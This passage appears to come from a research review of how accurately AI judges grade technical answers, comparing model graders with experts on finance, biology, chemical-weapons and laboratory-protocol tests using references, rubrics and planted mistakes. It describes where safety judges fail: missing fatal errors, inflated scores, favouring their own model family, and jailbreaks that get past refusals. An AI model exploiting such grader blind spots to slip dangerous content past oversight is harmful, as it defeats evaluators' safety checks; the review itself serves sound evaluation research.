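Competence in one field may not carry over to another. Fiedler removed the final answer letter from reasoning on MMLU-Pro questions and had judges assess what remained. The gap between their approval rates for right and wrong reasoning ranged from 0.09 to 0.67, depending on the judge and the subject. A harm judge that does well on computer security would need a separate test on virology.

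In a small follow-up, Chen and colleagues let judges decide which changes to an AI agent's instructions to keep. On factual questions, a judge whose AUC was clearly above 0.5 accepted no harmful changes but rejected 44% of the changes it should have kept. On mathematics, the agent scored 24% when a judge with an AUC of 0.43 chose the changes, and 35% when changes were kept at random. The sizes of these effects are uncertain because each condition had only two or three runs.

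### What a reference answer adds

Much of the clearest evidence that judges lack knowledge comes from experiments that supply it. For *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) had financial professionals write 160 questions with reference answers, which took about an hour per question. One question asks how a two-year telephone lease affects a company's accounts. The company pays $3,000 when the lease starts and $9,000 at the end of each year. The reference answer spreads the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, so the expense for the first nine months is $7,875. A grader who didn't know the accounting rule could easily accept $3,000, the amount the company had paid by then.

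Six models answered these questions and 40 more on mathematics and reasoning. Three people graded each of the 1,200 answers, and the researchers dropped the 14% on which the graders reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then served as judges. In one test, they saw pairs of one right and one wrong answer and had to pick the right one. The table shows their agreement with the human graders, measured by Cohen's kappa.

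| Judge | Could it answer the question? | No reference | Its own answer as reference | Expert's reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Yes | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o | No | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Yes | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | No | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Phi-4 | Yes | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| Phi-4 | No | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |

These results are better evidence of a knowledge limit than the F1 scores on MMLU-Pro. Every pair has exactly one right answer, so a shortage of right answers on hard questions can't explain the drop. The same judges also did well once they had the expert's answer, so the pairs weren't simply too hard to compare.

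A weaker judge with good references can therefore beat a stronger judge without them. When the judges graded one answer at a time, Qwen 2.5 7B with expert references had a kappa of 0.54 on questions it could answer and 0.56 on questions it couldn't. GPT-4o without references had kappas of 0.46 and 0.16.

The reference has to be correct, but an expert doesn't have to write it. On questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly, the five judges' average kappa was 0.46 with no reference, 0.69 with an expert's answer and 0.61 with a GPT-4o answer that people had checked. It fell to 0.21 with a reference that the researchers had altered to make it subtly wrong. Unchecked references are risky. Krumdick and colleagues reviewed GPT-4's reference answers for the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions taken from MT-Bench and found that 15 were wrong or relied on faulty reasoning.

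Newer models still benefit from references. The company Knowlytix reports a test in which Claude Opus 4.6 graded answers to 454 questions about financial documents. It approved 40% of the wrong answers when it had neither the documents nor the true answers, 32% when it had the full source document, and 7% when it had the true answer and strict grading instructions. If this result holds more widely, giving a harm judge a chemistry textbook or a search engine may help much less than giving it the specific fact it needs.

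The choice of judge makes little difference among recent models when the references are clear. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol grade the same answers to puzzles. Kappa between judges was always above 0.81, and changing the judge changed no model's score by more than 1.6 points. Opus 4.8 had favored Claude models by 1.4 points in an earlier version with fragmentary references, but completing the references removed that preference.

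Rubrics help too, though they usually contain less of the answer. In *FrontierFinance* (2026), a test of long financial tasks, a model's grades had a correlation of 0.20 with experts' grades when its prompt was written by someone without financial expertise, and 0.63 when it was given a detailed rubric. Human graders using the rubric reached a correlation of 0.97 with the lead expert, so the model either couldn't apply parts of the rubric or lacked necessary knowledge that wasn't in it.

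### From correct answers to dangerous ones

These experiments bear most directly on one part of a harm judge's task, deciding whether a technical detail is correct. A judge without a reference answer usually needs to know the answer itself, and even then it may fail to use what it knows. References are much harder to supply for dangerous procedures than for accounting questions, because someone has to write or check a working recipe and then keep it secure. But one reference can be used to grade thousands of answers, so experts spend their time preparing the test instead of grading every response. Expert-written rubrics in biology rely on the same division of labor.

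A judge that relies on one expert's reference might also dismiss a workable route that the expert never considered. That would be the worst kind of miss for a safety evaluation, because the model would have produced something new.

Grading an answer for correctness is also stricter than grading it for usefulness in a laboratory. Krumdick and colleagues told their graders to reject an answer if any part of it was wrong. That rule would fail a benzoic acid handout with the wrong melting point, although a student could follow it and still get crystals. Replacing water with ethanol is also a single error, but it ruins the procedure. A judge of harm has to know which errors matter and which ones a reader would notice and fix, and an answer key doesn't usually contain that information.

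The experiments also don't show which way a harm judge will err when it is unsure. Finding out would require tests on texts about hazardous subjects. The judges in these experiments tended to answer "correct", but a harm judge usually has to decide whether a text is dangerous. A model trained to be cautious might flag anything on an alarming topic, while another might dismiss a dangerous procedure because it looks like ordinary chemistry.

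## How closely AI graders agree with domain experts

If AI judges make mistakes because they lack subject knowledge, their scores should differ from those of people who have it. Several research groups have tested this by having both a model and biologists, chemists or materials scientists grade the same answers. The results range from near-parity to errors of more than 20 points on a 100-point scale, and depend heavily on how much of the experts' knowledge was included in the model's instructions.

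### Biology answers and a checklist

Dev and colleagues used answers from Mistral-7B, a small model, to 48 open-ended questions about specialized biology. Doctoral-level biologists had written a checklist of one to 22 items for each question, and an answer earned one point for each item it contained, with no partial points. Three biologists with doctorates scored every answer, and the researchers treated their average as the correct score.

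Five models then graded the answers with the same checklists. The table gives each model's mean absolute error as a share of the full scale. On a ten-item checklist, an error of 0.120 means the model's total was typically 1.2 items away from the biologists' average.

| Grader | Whole checklist in one prompt | One item per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.120 | 0.144 |
| GPT-4o | 0.131 | 0.146 |
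| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.152 | 0.136 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.263 | 0.155 |

Three research assistants who had taken no more than introductory biology in college also used the checklists to grade the answers. Their average error was 0.187, higher than GPT-4.1's but lower than Claude 3.5 Haiku's.

The evidence that GPT-4.1 is more accurate than the assistants is weak. Its error was 0.053 lower than theirs on average over three runs. When the researchers controlled for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 0.015 and was no longer statistically significant. The non-expert baseline in that analysis is 0.137, so at least one assistant was probably about as accurate as GPT-4.1. The study was also small, and the researchers calculated that it could reliably detect only differences of 0.080 or more.

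It also isn't clear how much outside help the assistants had. The report's main text says their instructions discouraged web searches, but an appendix says the researchers neither encouraged nor discouraged using the internet or AI tools.

The right-hand column of the table shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku's error fell from 0.263 to 0.155, close to GPT-4.1's, when it had to check only one item at a time. It seems to have had enough biology knowledge to recognize each item, and its poor result seems to have come mainly from having to track many items at once. Dev and colleagues found that splitting a general rubric into sub-criteria hurt, but splitting helped here, probably because the items were concrete facts that an answer either contained or didn't.

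None of this tests whether a judge can grade answers that require more knowledge than it has. GPT-4.1 is a much stronger model than Mistral-7B and could probably have answered many of the questions better. The graders also had checklists of what to look for. When a developer assesses its newest model, however, the answers may draw on more knowledge of biology than any available judge has.

In a second biology test, Dev and colleagues had AI agents order DNA sequences through a supplier's software. Seven models made ten attempts each, and one of three doctoral-level biologists scored each log from 0 to 6. GPT-4.1's error as a grader was only 0.038. Much of the grading involved judging how far the agent had got with its order, which is easier to tell from a log than an experiment's soundness is from a protocol.

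The same test shows that a low mean absolute error can be misleading. When the researchers tried another prompt, which software had tuned automatically, four models had exactly the same average error, 0.188, most likely because all four gave every log the same score. A grader that can't tell a success from a failure can therefore have an error below 0.19 on this test. The research assistants' 0.187 comes from different material, but an error of that size isn't necessarily good.

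The questions and checklists for the main biology test came from an earlier RAND study, *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (Persaud, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which used a model to grade 11 language models on common laboratory techniques. Persaud and colleagues reported that their grader was on par with human experts in preliminary checks, but said they would need a more rigorous study of its accuracy to draw decisive conclusions. The 2026 study is more rigorous, but its graders still had the experts' checklists and read the work of a weak model.

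### General rating scales and stronger models

Developers face something closer to a judge that is weaker than the models it grades and has no checklist for each question. In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to judge 12 commercial models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on chemical and biological danger. The larger GPT-4o answered 69% of their biology questions and 67% of their chemistry questions correctly, while GPT-5.5 answered 88% and 80%. The judge therefore almost certainly knew less than most of the models it graded.

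For each answer, the judge gave up to 25 points for each of four general qualities:

- completeness
- how practical the instructions were
- how easily someone could get the materials
- innovation, meaning how far the answer went beyond public sources

It also graded five-round conversations in which an automated attacker pressed a model for dangerous help, scoring the model's resistance from 0 to 100.

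Three experts in chemical and biological safety scored 50 of the answers and 50 of the conversations. They didn't know which model had produced each item or how the judge had scored it. The experts agreed well with each other: their intraclass correlations were 0.85 on the answers and 0.91 on the conversations. The judge's agreement with their average was only 0.51 on both.

The judge was better at ranking items. Its rank correlation with the experts, where 1 means an identical order, was 0.63 for the answers and 0.78 for the conversations. But its scores were far too high, overstating the harmfulness of the answers by an average of 18.4 points out of 100 and the safety of the conversations by 23.8.

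GPT-4o-mini overstated harm in one case and understated it in the other, so neither overcaution nor laxity explains both errors. It may instead tend to give high scores, whatever the scale measures.

The size of the error also depended on how dangerous the item was. The table shows the median number of points by which the judge's score exceeded the experts', grouped by the experts' verdict.

| Experts' verdict | Harm score of answers | Safety score of conversations |
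|---|---|---|
| Safe | +31.7 | +3.5 |
| Borderline | +25.5 | +33.2 |
| Unsafe | +2.3 | +46.0 |

On single answers, the judge scored the dangerous ones nearly correctly but rated the harmless ones far too dangerous, so it would mostly raise false alarms. On conversations, it would mostly miss unsafe behavior, because it scored the safe ones nearly correctly but gave far too much credit to models that had given in. In both cases, its scores for safe and unsafe items were too close together. The experiments on exam questions left open how a judge errs on hazardous subjects it doesn't understand well, and these results partly answer that by showing that the same model can err in either direction, depending on what it has to score.

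Some of the false alarms may be due to the questions' topic. Of the 200 questions, 84 came from a benchmark on laboratory safety. Advice on storing a toxic chemical safely uses many of the same words as advice on misusing it, so a judge with little knowledge of chemistry might give both a high score.

Jin and colleagues conclude that the judge can rank models but can't measure absolute risk. They are clearly right about absolute risk, but it is doubtful that the judge can rank models by harm score. The experts scored 50 answers that ranged from harmless to dangerous, and putting such a varied set in rough order is much easier than ranking 12 models whose average harm scores all fell between 69 and 78.

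The judge, GPT-4o-mini, also seems to have been biased toward giving its own model family higher harm scores. Jin and colleagues had five other models rescore 360 answers. GPT-4o-mini scored answers from GPT models 7.9 points higher than the other judges did on average, but answers from other families only 1.4 to 2.6 points higher. That difference of five or six points is more than half the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 12 models.

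The experts disagreed most about innovation, the part of the score closest to uplift. Two gave average scores of 4.4 and 4.1 out of 25, and the third gave 9.8. Krippendorff's alpha, an agreement measure on which 1 is perfect, was 0.54 for innovation and 0.82 for the total harm score. Specialists in chemical and biological safety can evidently agree on whether instructions are complete but disagree about how much of the content is already public. A judge with a search engine might do better than they do at determining what is public.

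### Whether a procedure would work

Experts can also disagree about feasibility, which is where a harm judge would most need their help. In *Towards Fully-Automated Materials Discovery*, Kim, Jeon and colleagues (2025) had eight materials scientists score 20 recipes that GPT-4o-mini and o1-mini had written for making materials such as battery components. All eight had experience making materials in the lab. They spent an average of 23 minutes on each recipe and rated each one from 1 to 5 on seven criteria, two of which required comparing it with the published procedure or results.

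The best judge was a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, whose overall scores had a correlation of 0.75 with the scientists' average. An August version reached 0.61. The August version did better against only the three scientists most confident in their ratings, with a correlation of 0.80 compared with 0.63 for the November version. With 20 recipes, a correlation of 0.75 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.90, so the study can't show which version is better. ROUGE, the word-overlap score that separated harmful from harmless answers well in Yang and colleagues' tests, had a correlation of −0.12 with the eight scientists.

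The scientists agreed fairly well about whether a recipe used suitable materials, with an intraclass correlation of 0.80. The correlation was −0.58 for whether anyone could realistically carry out the procedure in a lab. A negative value means their ratings did not consistently separate the more feasible recipes from the less feasible ones. Either they disagreed about which recipes would work, or the recipes were so similar in feasibility that small differences of opinion outweighed the real differences.

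The three most confident scientists agreed about feasibility, with a correlation of 0.70. They may have known more than the others, but they all came from the same organization, so they may just have shared the same habits and equipment.

In this study, the judge's correlation of 0.75 is not evidence that it could recognize a workable procedure, because the eight experts had no stable opinion on which procedures would work. A larger panel might have produced a more stable average. But if experts can't tell whether a procedure will work by reading it, someone has to test it to find out.

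Dev and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Szymanski and colleagues as evidence that language-model judges have also correlated poorly with experts in other specialized domains. Dev and colleagues' own results are better, probably in part because of the detailed checklists.

### Matching averages

*LabCompiler* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest match between models and experts. It describes a system that turns written biology protocols into instructions for people and laboratory robots. In one test, an AI system had to repair a mistake in a protocol, such as incubation at 4 °C instead of 37 °C. Two AI judges, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each repair with a correct reference version and gave 2 points for a full repair, 1 for a partial one and 0 for a failure.

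Eight biologists with three to five years of research or laboratory experience then rescored 30% of the responses on the same scale. Two of them scored each response independently, without knowing which system had written it or how the judges had scored it. The biologists did the same for three other tasks, such as checking whether code for a laboratory device matched the protocol. Across the tasks, the biologists' average scores differed from the judges' by less than two points out of 100.

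This result is remarkable because some of the repairs came from models newer than the judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. It fits the pattern from the accounting questions, where a judge with an expert's reference could grade answers to questions it couldn't answer itself.

But two graders can have the same average score and disagree about every answer. Suppose the experts give four repairs 2, 2, 0 and 0 points, and a judge gives them 0, 0, 2 and 2. Both averages are 1, and the judge is wrong every time. Real judges are unlikely to be wrong that often. Still, matching averages show only that a judge's errors cancel out over the whole set. That is good enough for estimating how often models succeed, but a filter that decides on one answer at a time needs a judge that grades individual answers correctly.

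Matching average scores over a whole task also don't show whether the judges favored a particular system. On repairs, the basic version of LabCompiler beat the best competing model without such a framework by 1.5 points, while experts' and judges' scores differed by as much as 1.8 points. The ranking could change if the judges were generous to only one system, but not if they were equally generous to all of them.

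### Labels from people without training in the field

Developers of general harm judges usually report high agreement with people, but those people are seldom chemists or biologists, and their instructions often don't require knowledge of either field. HarmBench, for example, is a widely used collection of harmful requests on subjects such as cybercrime, misinformation and harassment. According to Dev and colleagues, three people marked each answer 0 or 1, with 0 meaning that the model had refused the request. A reader without training can usually tell whether a model has written a harassing message.

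Dev and colleagues also tested the graders on HarmBench. Using a single rubric, the five models had errors between 0.098 and 0.146, a much narrower range than on the biology checklists. Claude 3.5 Haiku, by far the worst grader in biology, had an error of 0.133, slightly lower than GPT-4o mini's. GPT-4.1's error of 0.098 was slightly lower than its error in biology, but HarmBench tests a different skill, recognizing that a model has complied.

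Some researchers explicitly exclude technical correctness from judgments of harm. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), people rated answers to HarmBench requests from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers labeled 2,370 answers themselves and hired labelers, who had to pass a ten-example quiz, for another 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the hired labelers' assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts. The researchers instructed labelers to assess intent and compliance, so malicious code that would never run could still count as harmful.

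If benzoic acid crystals were dangerous, labelers correctly following that rule would give both the water and ethanol handouts a 5. A judge that did the same could reach 99% agreement with its human labels even if it could not assess solubility at all. Wan and colleagues' labels have the same limitation.

These labels measure compliance, which is the right thing to measure if a company doesn't want its model to try to help with a weapon, even incompetently. But agreement with them isn't evidence that the judge can assess danger in a technical field.

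A judge that agrees closely with people on one set of answers doesn't always do so on new ones, even when the labels need no expertise. *A Coin Flip for Safety* reports that four published judges did only slightly better than chance against its human labels, although earlier validations of such judges had found high agreement. The researchers had labeled only answers that another judge, a version of StrongReject, had already flagged. That removed most of the plain refusals, which almost any judge would classify correctly, and left answers that were hard to classify. A judge's agreement with people therefore depends heavily on how many easy cases the test contains.

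### What developers should report

McCaslin and colleagues want developers to disclose enough about their graders for outsiders to make these distinctions. Their standard, STREAM, applies to the reports that developers publish alongside new models. They cite OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini as an example of model grading in chemical and biological evaluations.

For any test with open-ended answers, a developer following the standard should state who wrote the rubric, what their qualifications were and whether anyone checked their work. If people did the grading, the developer should give:

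- their number, qualifications and recruitment
- whether they knew who or what had written each answer
- how many of them graded each answer, and how they settled disagreements
- a statistic for how well they agreed

If a model graded the test, the developer should name it, describe any modifications to it, give an example of its prompt and explain how repeated scores were combined. The developer should also say whether it compared the model's grades with those of human experts or another automated grader. If it compared them with experts' grades, it should report the number of experts, their qualifications, how closely the model agreed with them, and whether the comparison covered the whole test or a sample.

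This would be much better than an unexplained score, but a developer can meet the requirement with weak evidence. A developer that does no validation still gets full credit if it briefly explains why. This is consistent with STREAM's purpose, which is to rate the quality of reporting, not the quality of the evaluation. A comparison with another automated grader also counts as validation, although two models may agree because they make the same mistakes.

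The choice of statistic also matters. McCaslin and colleagues accept rank correlation, among other measures, but rank correlation doesn't show whether a judge's scores are too high. Jin and colleagues' judge had a rank correlation of 0.63 with the experts on harmful answers, even though its scores were 18 points too high. On the 50 answers that both graded, the experts' average harm score was 42 and the judge's was 60. If a developer had decided in advance that an average below 50 would rule out a dangerous capability, it would rule the capability out using the experts' scores but not the judge's.

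A more informative report would add the average difference between the judge's scores and the experts', and would give the judge's errors separately for answers the experts considered dangerous and for those they considered harmless. Errors that all go in one direction can badly distort a measured rate, as the example of a judge with 88% agreement showed. It would also help to report how well the judge does on the questions, because a developer can currently meet all of STREAM's criteria for automated graders without revealing that the judge does much worse on them than the model it graded.

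### The expertise in a rubric

When a grader and an expert apply the same rubric, their agreement mostly shows that the grader can follow the rubric. The rubric's author still needed expertise. Dev and colleagues' research assistants had almost no biology background, yet on average they came within about two items in ten of the doctoral-level biologists. They could hardly have done that without the checklists, though the study had no comparison group without them. In *FrontierFinance*, where the researchers varied the instructions, a detailed rubric brought a model's grades much closer to the experts'.

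Researchers could test how much expertise a rubric contains by having experts and non-experts grade the same answers with and without it. If non-experts do badly without the rubric but match the experts with it, the rubric is supplying the knowledge they lack. If they still fall short with the rubric, grading requires knowledge that the rubric's author didn't or couldn't write down.

This division of labor saves a lot of time and money. In Dev and colleagues' study, each research assistant took about four hours to grade the 48 biology answers, at a cost of $240. GPT-4.1 graded them in 16 seconds for 16 cents. Biologists would cost more than research assistants, and a developer may need to grade thousands of answers from every new model.

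However, a rubric covers only what its author thought of, and agreement between graders doesn't show what the author left out. Suppose a checklist for the benzoic acid handout has six items: dissolve the solid in hot water, add a little extra liquid, cool slowly, chill in ice, scratch the flask if no crystals appear, and filter. The ethanol version fails only the item about water and scores five out of six. A chemist and a layperson who both followed the checklist would give the same score, 83%, to a procedure that produces no crystals.

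The author could give zero to any answer without water. That would catch the ethanol version but also fail an answer that used another solvent that works. Choosing such rules well takes more expertise than listing the steps, because the author has to know which mistakes are fatal and which alternatives are acceptable. McCaslin and colleagues note that Persaud's team at RAND started with criteria that were too rigid and had to correct them. Persaud and colleagues list the order of steps among the problems they had yet to solve. A simple checklist gives a protocol that includes every step the same score whether or not the steps are in the right order.

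Rubrics are harder to write for more capable models. A checklist that works for Mistral-7B's answers, most of which probably follow textbook methods or fall short of them, may not anticipate an unusual route from a much stronger model. An AI grader and a biologist who both followed the checklist would give that answer a low score, so their agreement would stay high even though both had missed it. To catch such answers, a developer would need experts to read a sample of each new model's responses without the rubric, including some that scored badly.

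## Tests with known answers: planted mistakes, vetted procedures and code that is run

When a judge and an expert give the same verdict, they may both have missed the same mistake. A known-answer test avoids this problem by using texts already known to be right or wrong. The two benzoic acid handouts would make a very small test of this kind. A judge that can assess the procedure should give the ethanol version a lower score.

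Researchers can plant a mistake in a good procedure, as in the ethanol version, or use procedures that chemists have already checked. They can often find out whether computer code works by running it.

### Two ways to grade an answer

*Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026) tested two graders on detailed answers to questions about chemical weapons.

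The first was a keyword rubric from an earlier study. Its designers put each question many times to a version of Claude that doesn't refuse dangerous requests, then listed the technical terms that came up often in the answers, such as temperatures and reagents. A response scores a point for each listed term it contains. Biologists wrote the checklists that Dev and colleagues tested, but this rubric came from a model's answers, so it mainly measures how closely a response resembles what Claude would write.

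The second grader, which Kaunismaa and colleagues designed, is an anchored comparison. A strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, compares the response with an "anchor", another model's answer to the same question. Each task has three or four parts. For each part, Gemini lists the technical differences between the two answers, judges which answer is better on each difference and how much it matters, and scores both answers from 1 to 5. The final score is based on the average gap between the two answers' scores across all parts and several anchors. It runs from 0 to 8, and 4 means that the response is as good as the anchors.

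Unlike a reference answer, an anchor doesn't have to be right. If the two answers name different solvents, Gemini has to use its own knowledge of chemistry to decide which is better, and the anchor only draws attention to the difference. If both name the same wrong solvent, Gemini will probably overlook it, because it is told to skip details the answers share.

### Planted mistakes

Kaunismaa and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write good answers and GPT-4.1 add mistakes to them, such as wrong temperatures, unsuitable solvents or steps in the wrong order. GPT-4.1 used a subtlety scale from 1 to 10, where changing 100 °C to 250 °C is level 1 and changing it to 105 °C is level 10. The researchers stopped at level 6 because the subtlest changes were arguably not mistakes.

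They also tried three other models as the judge in the anchored comparison. The table gives the percentage of planted mistakes that lowered the score.

| Grader | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 6 | Average of all levels tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.6 | 51.7 | 35.7 | 50.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.5 | 37.9 | 24.1 | 34.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.1 | 37.6 | 22.0 | 34.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 43.9 | 26.1 | 20.8 | 28.6 |
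| Keyword rubric | 21.2 | 11.2 | 5.2 | 10.5 |

The rubric did poorly because a mistake lowers the score only if it removes a listed term, and most details in a long procedure aren't listed. The solvent in the benzoic acid handout might not be listed either, because Kaunismaa and colleagues' instructions for writing such rubrics exclude everyday words like "water" unless they are critically important.

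Gemini 2.5 Pro caught five times as many mistakes as the rubric but still missed about half. At level 1, where GPT-4.1 was told to plant "very obvious and somewhat absurd" mistakes, Gemini missed more than a quarter.

The four models used the same method, so the gap between 28.6% and 50.9% must come from the models. This is fairly direct evidence that a harm judge's ability matters when nobody gives it the answer. It doesn't show whether the weaker judges lacked the chemistry knowledge or had it but failed to apply it, as models often did in Sun and colleagues' experiments.

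Asking a judge the same question several times wouldn't have exposed the problem, because Llama 4 Maverick caught the fewest mistakes of the four judges but was also the most consistent. When the researchers repeated comparisons of the same two answers, 81% of Maverick's points agreed in some form with its other attempts, compared with 77% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

These percentages depend on GPT-4.1's decisions about what counted as a mistake and another prompted model's decisions about whether the judge's evaluation had caught it. A chemist might disagree with some of those decisions. The percentages also don't measure how often a judge marked down correct details, so a judge that complained about everything would catch every mistake. Gemini 2.5 Pro is no longer a leading model, and a current one would probably catch more mistakes.

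### How a grader can agree with experts and miss the mistakes

The same two graders look much better when they are tested on agreement with human experts. Surge AI, a company that supplies human graders, recruited chemical weapons experts to compare 120 pairs of answers written by models of differing ability and choose the answer in each pair that would be more useful to a novice trying to carry out the task. Gemini's comparison matched the experts' choice on 88% of the pairs, and the rubric matched it on 75%. Always choosing the longer answer matched it on 72%.

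The rubric beat the rule of picking the longer answer by about four of the 120 pairs, which could easily be chance. It was worse at reflecting how strongly the experts preferred one answer. Its rank correlation with their ratings was 0.32, compared with 0.43 for length and 0.54 for Gemini's comparison.

A grader can reach 75% agreement while catching only a tenth of planted mistakes because, in most pairs, a single mistake doesn't decide which answer is better. Suppose one answer in each of 100 pairs comes from a stronger model and is more complete. The experts prefer it in 85 pairs. In the other 15 it contains a fatal mistake, so they prefer the less complete answer. A judge that always picks the more complete answer agrees with the experts 85% of the time, even though it detects no mistakes and is wrong on all 15 pairs with a fatal mistake.

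Averaging scores can hide a mistake that ruins the whole procedure, even when the judge notices it. Suppose an answer scores 5 on each of four parts, and then one solvent is changed so that nothing crystallizes. If the judge cuts that part to 1, the average falls only from 5 to 4. A plainer answer that works and scores 3.5 on every part would still rank below the broken one.

Kaunismaa and colleagues also used a slightly different method to get the 88% than the 50.9%. For the expert study, Gemini compared the two answers directly, without anchors. Afterward the experts read an earlier version of Gemini's evaluations and rated 72% of them at least 4 out of 5. Surge AI reported that Gemini had caught most of the errors the experts found. But it sometimes got numbers wrong when correcting an answer, and it sometimes justified flaws in the answer it already favored. The study cost about $20,500,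 or $171 per pair, which helps explain why such comparisons are small.

### Procedures that chemists had already vetted

A judge should also give high scores to procedures that are known to work. Kaunismaa and colleagues took articles from *Organic Syntheses*, a journal of detailed, expert-vetted procedures for making ordinary chemicals. For each article, they had a model write a question that the article would answer. They then built rubrics and anchors from models' answers to those questions and graded the articles as if a model had written them.

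| Source of the answer | Rubric terms included | Anchored comparison (0 to 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | 40% | 4.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82% | 2.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 40% | 0.8 |

The rubric scored the vetted procedures level with Llama's answers and far below Claude's. The procedures lost points for differing from what models tend to write, though the models were probably wrong. On a dangerous topic, a rubric like this would cause a judge to miss some answers that give meaningful uplift.

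Kaunismaa and colleagues caution that this test probably exaggerates how bad rubrics are. The journal's procedures are research-level, and models are probably much worse at them than at the original questions. A rubric built from mostly correct answers would score a correct procedure more accurately.

The anchored comparison put the three sources in a sensible order, but its result is also less impressive than it looks. A model wrote each question to fit an article, which gives the article an advantage over any other answer. Even so, Gemini scored the vetted procedures only 0.6 points above parity with the anchors, and answers from another model, DeepSeek-R1, averaged 3.9.

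### Finding errors in laboratory protocols

Biologists want models that find mistakes in protocols because a bad protocol wastes weeks of work. Several benchmarks now measure this skill on ordinary laboratory methods. The results are relevant to harm judges because a judge that overlooked a fatal mistake in a dangerous protocol would raise a false alarm, and one that found fault with a working protocol would miss a real danger.

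*BioProBench* (Liu, Lv and colleagues, 2025) tested whether ten models could spot subtle planted errors, such as an altered number, in protocol steps. About half the steps contained an error, and biologists with doctorates had checked every item. The models were right 56% to 65% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

The models differed more in how readily they flagged items as wrong than in how well they told flawed items from correct ones. OpenAI's o3-mini found only 30% of the errors but, going by its published precision and recall, wrongly flagged only about 6% of the correct items. DeepSeek-R1 found 66% of the errors and wrongly flagged about 41% of the correct items. The gap between the two rates is about 25 percentage points for both models, so they discriminated about equally well.

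Having a model write out its reasoning mostly made it flag more items as wrong, including correct ones. With a prompt for structured reasoning, QwQ-32B found 89% of the errors, up from 54%, but it also faulted 61% of the correct items, up from about 29%. Its accuracy rose by only one point. Testing such a judge only on planted mistakes would greatly overstate its improvement.

Newer models find more errors but have the same trouble with correct protocols. In *BioPRM*, Shao, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested models on 2,649 short protocols, 1,304 of which contained planted errors. They also trained a small verifier, BioPRM, by adapting a version of Llama 3.1 8B with about 22,000 labeled protocols.

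| Model | Flawed protocols it caught | Correct protocols it faulted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 76% | 50% |
| GPT-6-luna | 75% | 43% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 73% | 35% |
| Qwen3.8-flash-next | 51% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-flash | 49% | 16% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, without the training | 9% | 5% |
| BioPRM | 80% | 9% |

If these protocols had been dangerous, a judge that based its harm verdict on whether Claude Sonnet 5 rated the steps as sound would have dismissed half of the working ones. This may overstate Sonnet's errors, because some of the faults that the models found could have been real. Shao and colleagues labeled a protocol correct if it contained no designated error, which doesn't guarantee that the experiment would succeed, and they had compressed each protocol into at most seven terse steps.

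BioPRM's result suggests that a small model can learn to check protocols well without a large model's general knowledge of biology. But language models planted the errors in both its training and test protocols, so it may partly have learned what planted errors look like. Shao and colleagues leave naturally occurring errors to future work. BioPRM was weakest on steps that relied on something earlier steps hadn't established, such as filtering off crystals before the flask has cooled. It correctly identified only 49% of those errors.

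Li and colleagues, whose AI judges matched biologists' average scores, tested models on 2,000 planted errors and 259 natural ones from protocols that student teams had written for iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified the right type of error in 51% of the planted cases but only 44% of the natural ones. Their LabCompiler system, which uses the same model, reached 54% on the natural errors, and 77% once it could consult notes drawn from earlier corrections. Such notes are an easy way to supply expertise, though someone first has to correct the protocols.

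Models were much better at noticing a missing step than at working out what it was. When Li and colleagues deleted a critical step, Claude Opus 5 named the type of error in 78% of cases, but its repairs scored only 39 out of 100. When they replaced a parameter or reagent instead, it named the type of error in 79% of cases and its repairs scored 61. A harm judge could therefore correctly call a text incomplete without knowing whether the gap would stop anyone.

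### How well experts do

Experts also find these tests hard. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes TroubleshootingBench, for which scientists with doctorates wrote down 52 protocols they had used themselves. For each protocol, they invented three realistic mistakes and described how the experiment would then fail. The person or model taking the test had to work out what had gone wrong. Twelve other experts with doctorates took it, and the 80th percentile of their scores was 36.4%. Every model OpenAI tested in August 2025 scored below that.

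Harm judges have less information than TroubleshootingBench's test-takers, because nobody tells the judges that the experiment failed. But the test was deliberately difficult, with unpublished protocols and mistakes that take hands-on experience to spot.

The task in BioLP-bench (2024) is closer to what a harm judge does. The test-taker must find the one change that would make an experiment fail and ignore harmless changes, such as substituting an equally effective solvent. Human experts scored about 38%. In the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), four open-weight models scored between 12.5% and 25%.

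These scores weaken the assumption that a domain expert's verdict is correct. If most specialists can't find the fatal mistake in a protocol from a neighboring field, then experts who grade a model's answers by reading them will also overlook many such mistakes. An evaluator could add a few answers with planted mistakes to the ones the experts grade and measure how many they catch. This check would have suited Kim and colleagues' eight materials scientists, who couldn't agree on which recipes were feasible.

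### Alarming answers that are wrong

Planted mistakes matter mainly because models make mistakes of their own when answering dangerous requests. They made many in the first years of research on jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's refusals. *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2024) collected answers in which a model had stopped refusing but produced something useless. Some were incoherent or off topic, and others gave confident instructions that were factually wrong.

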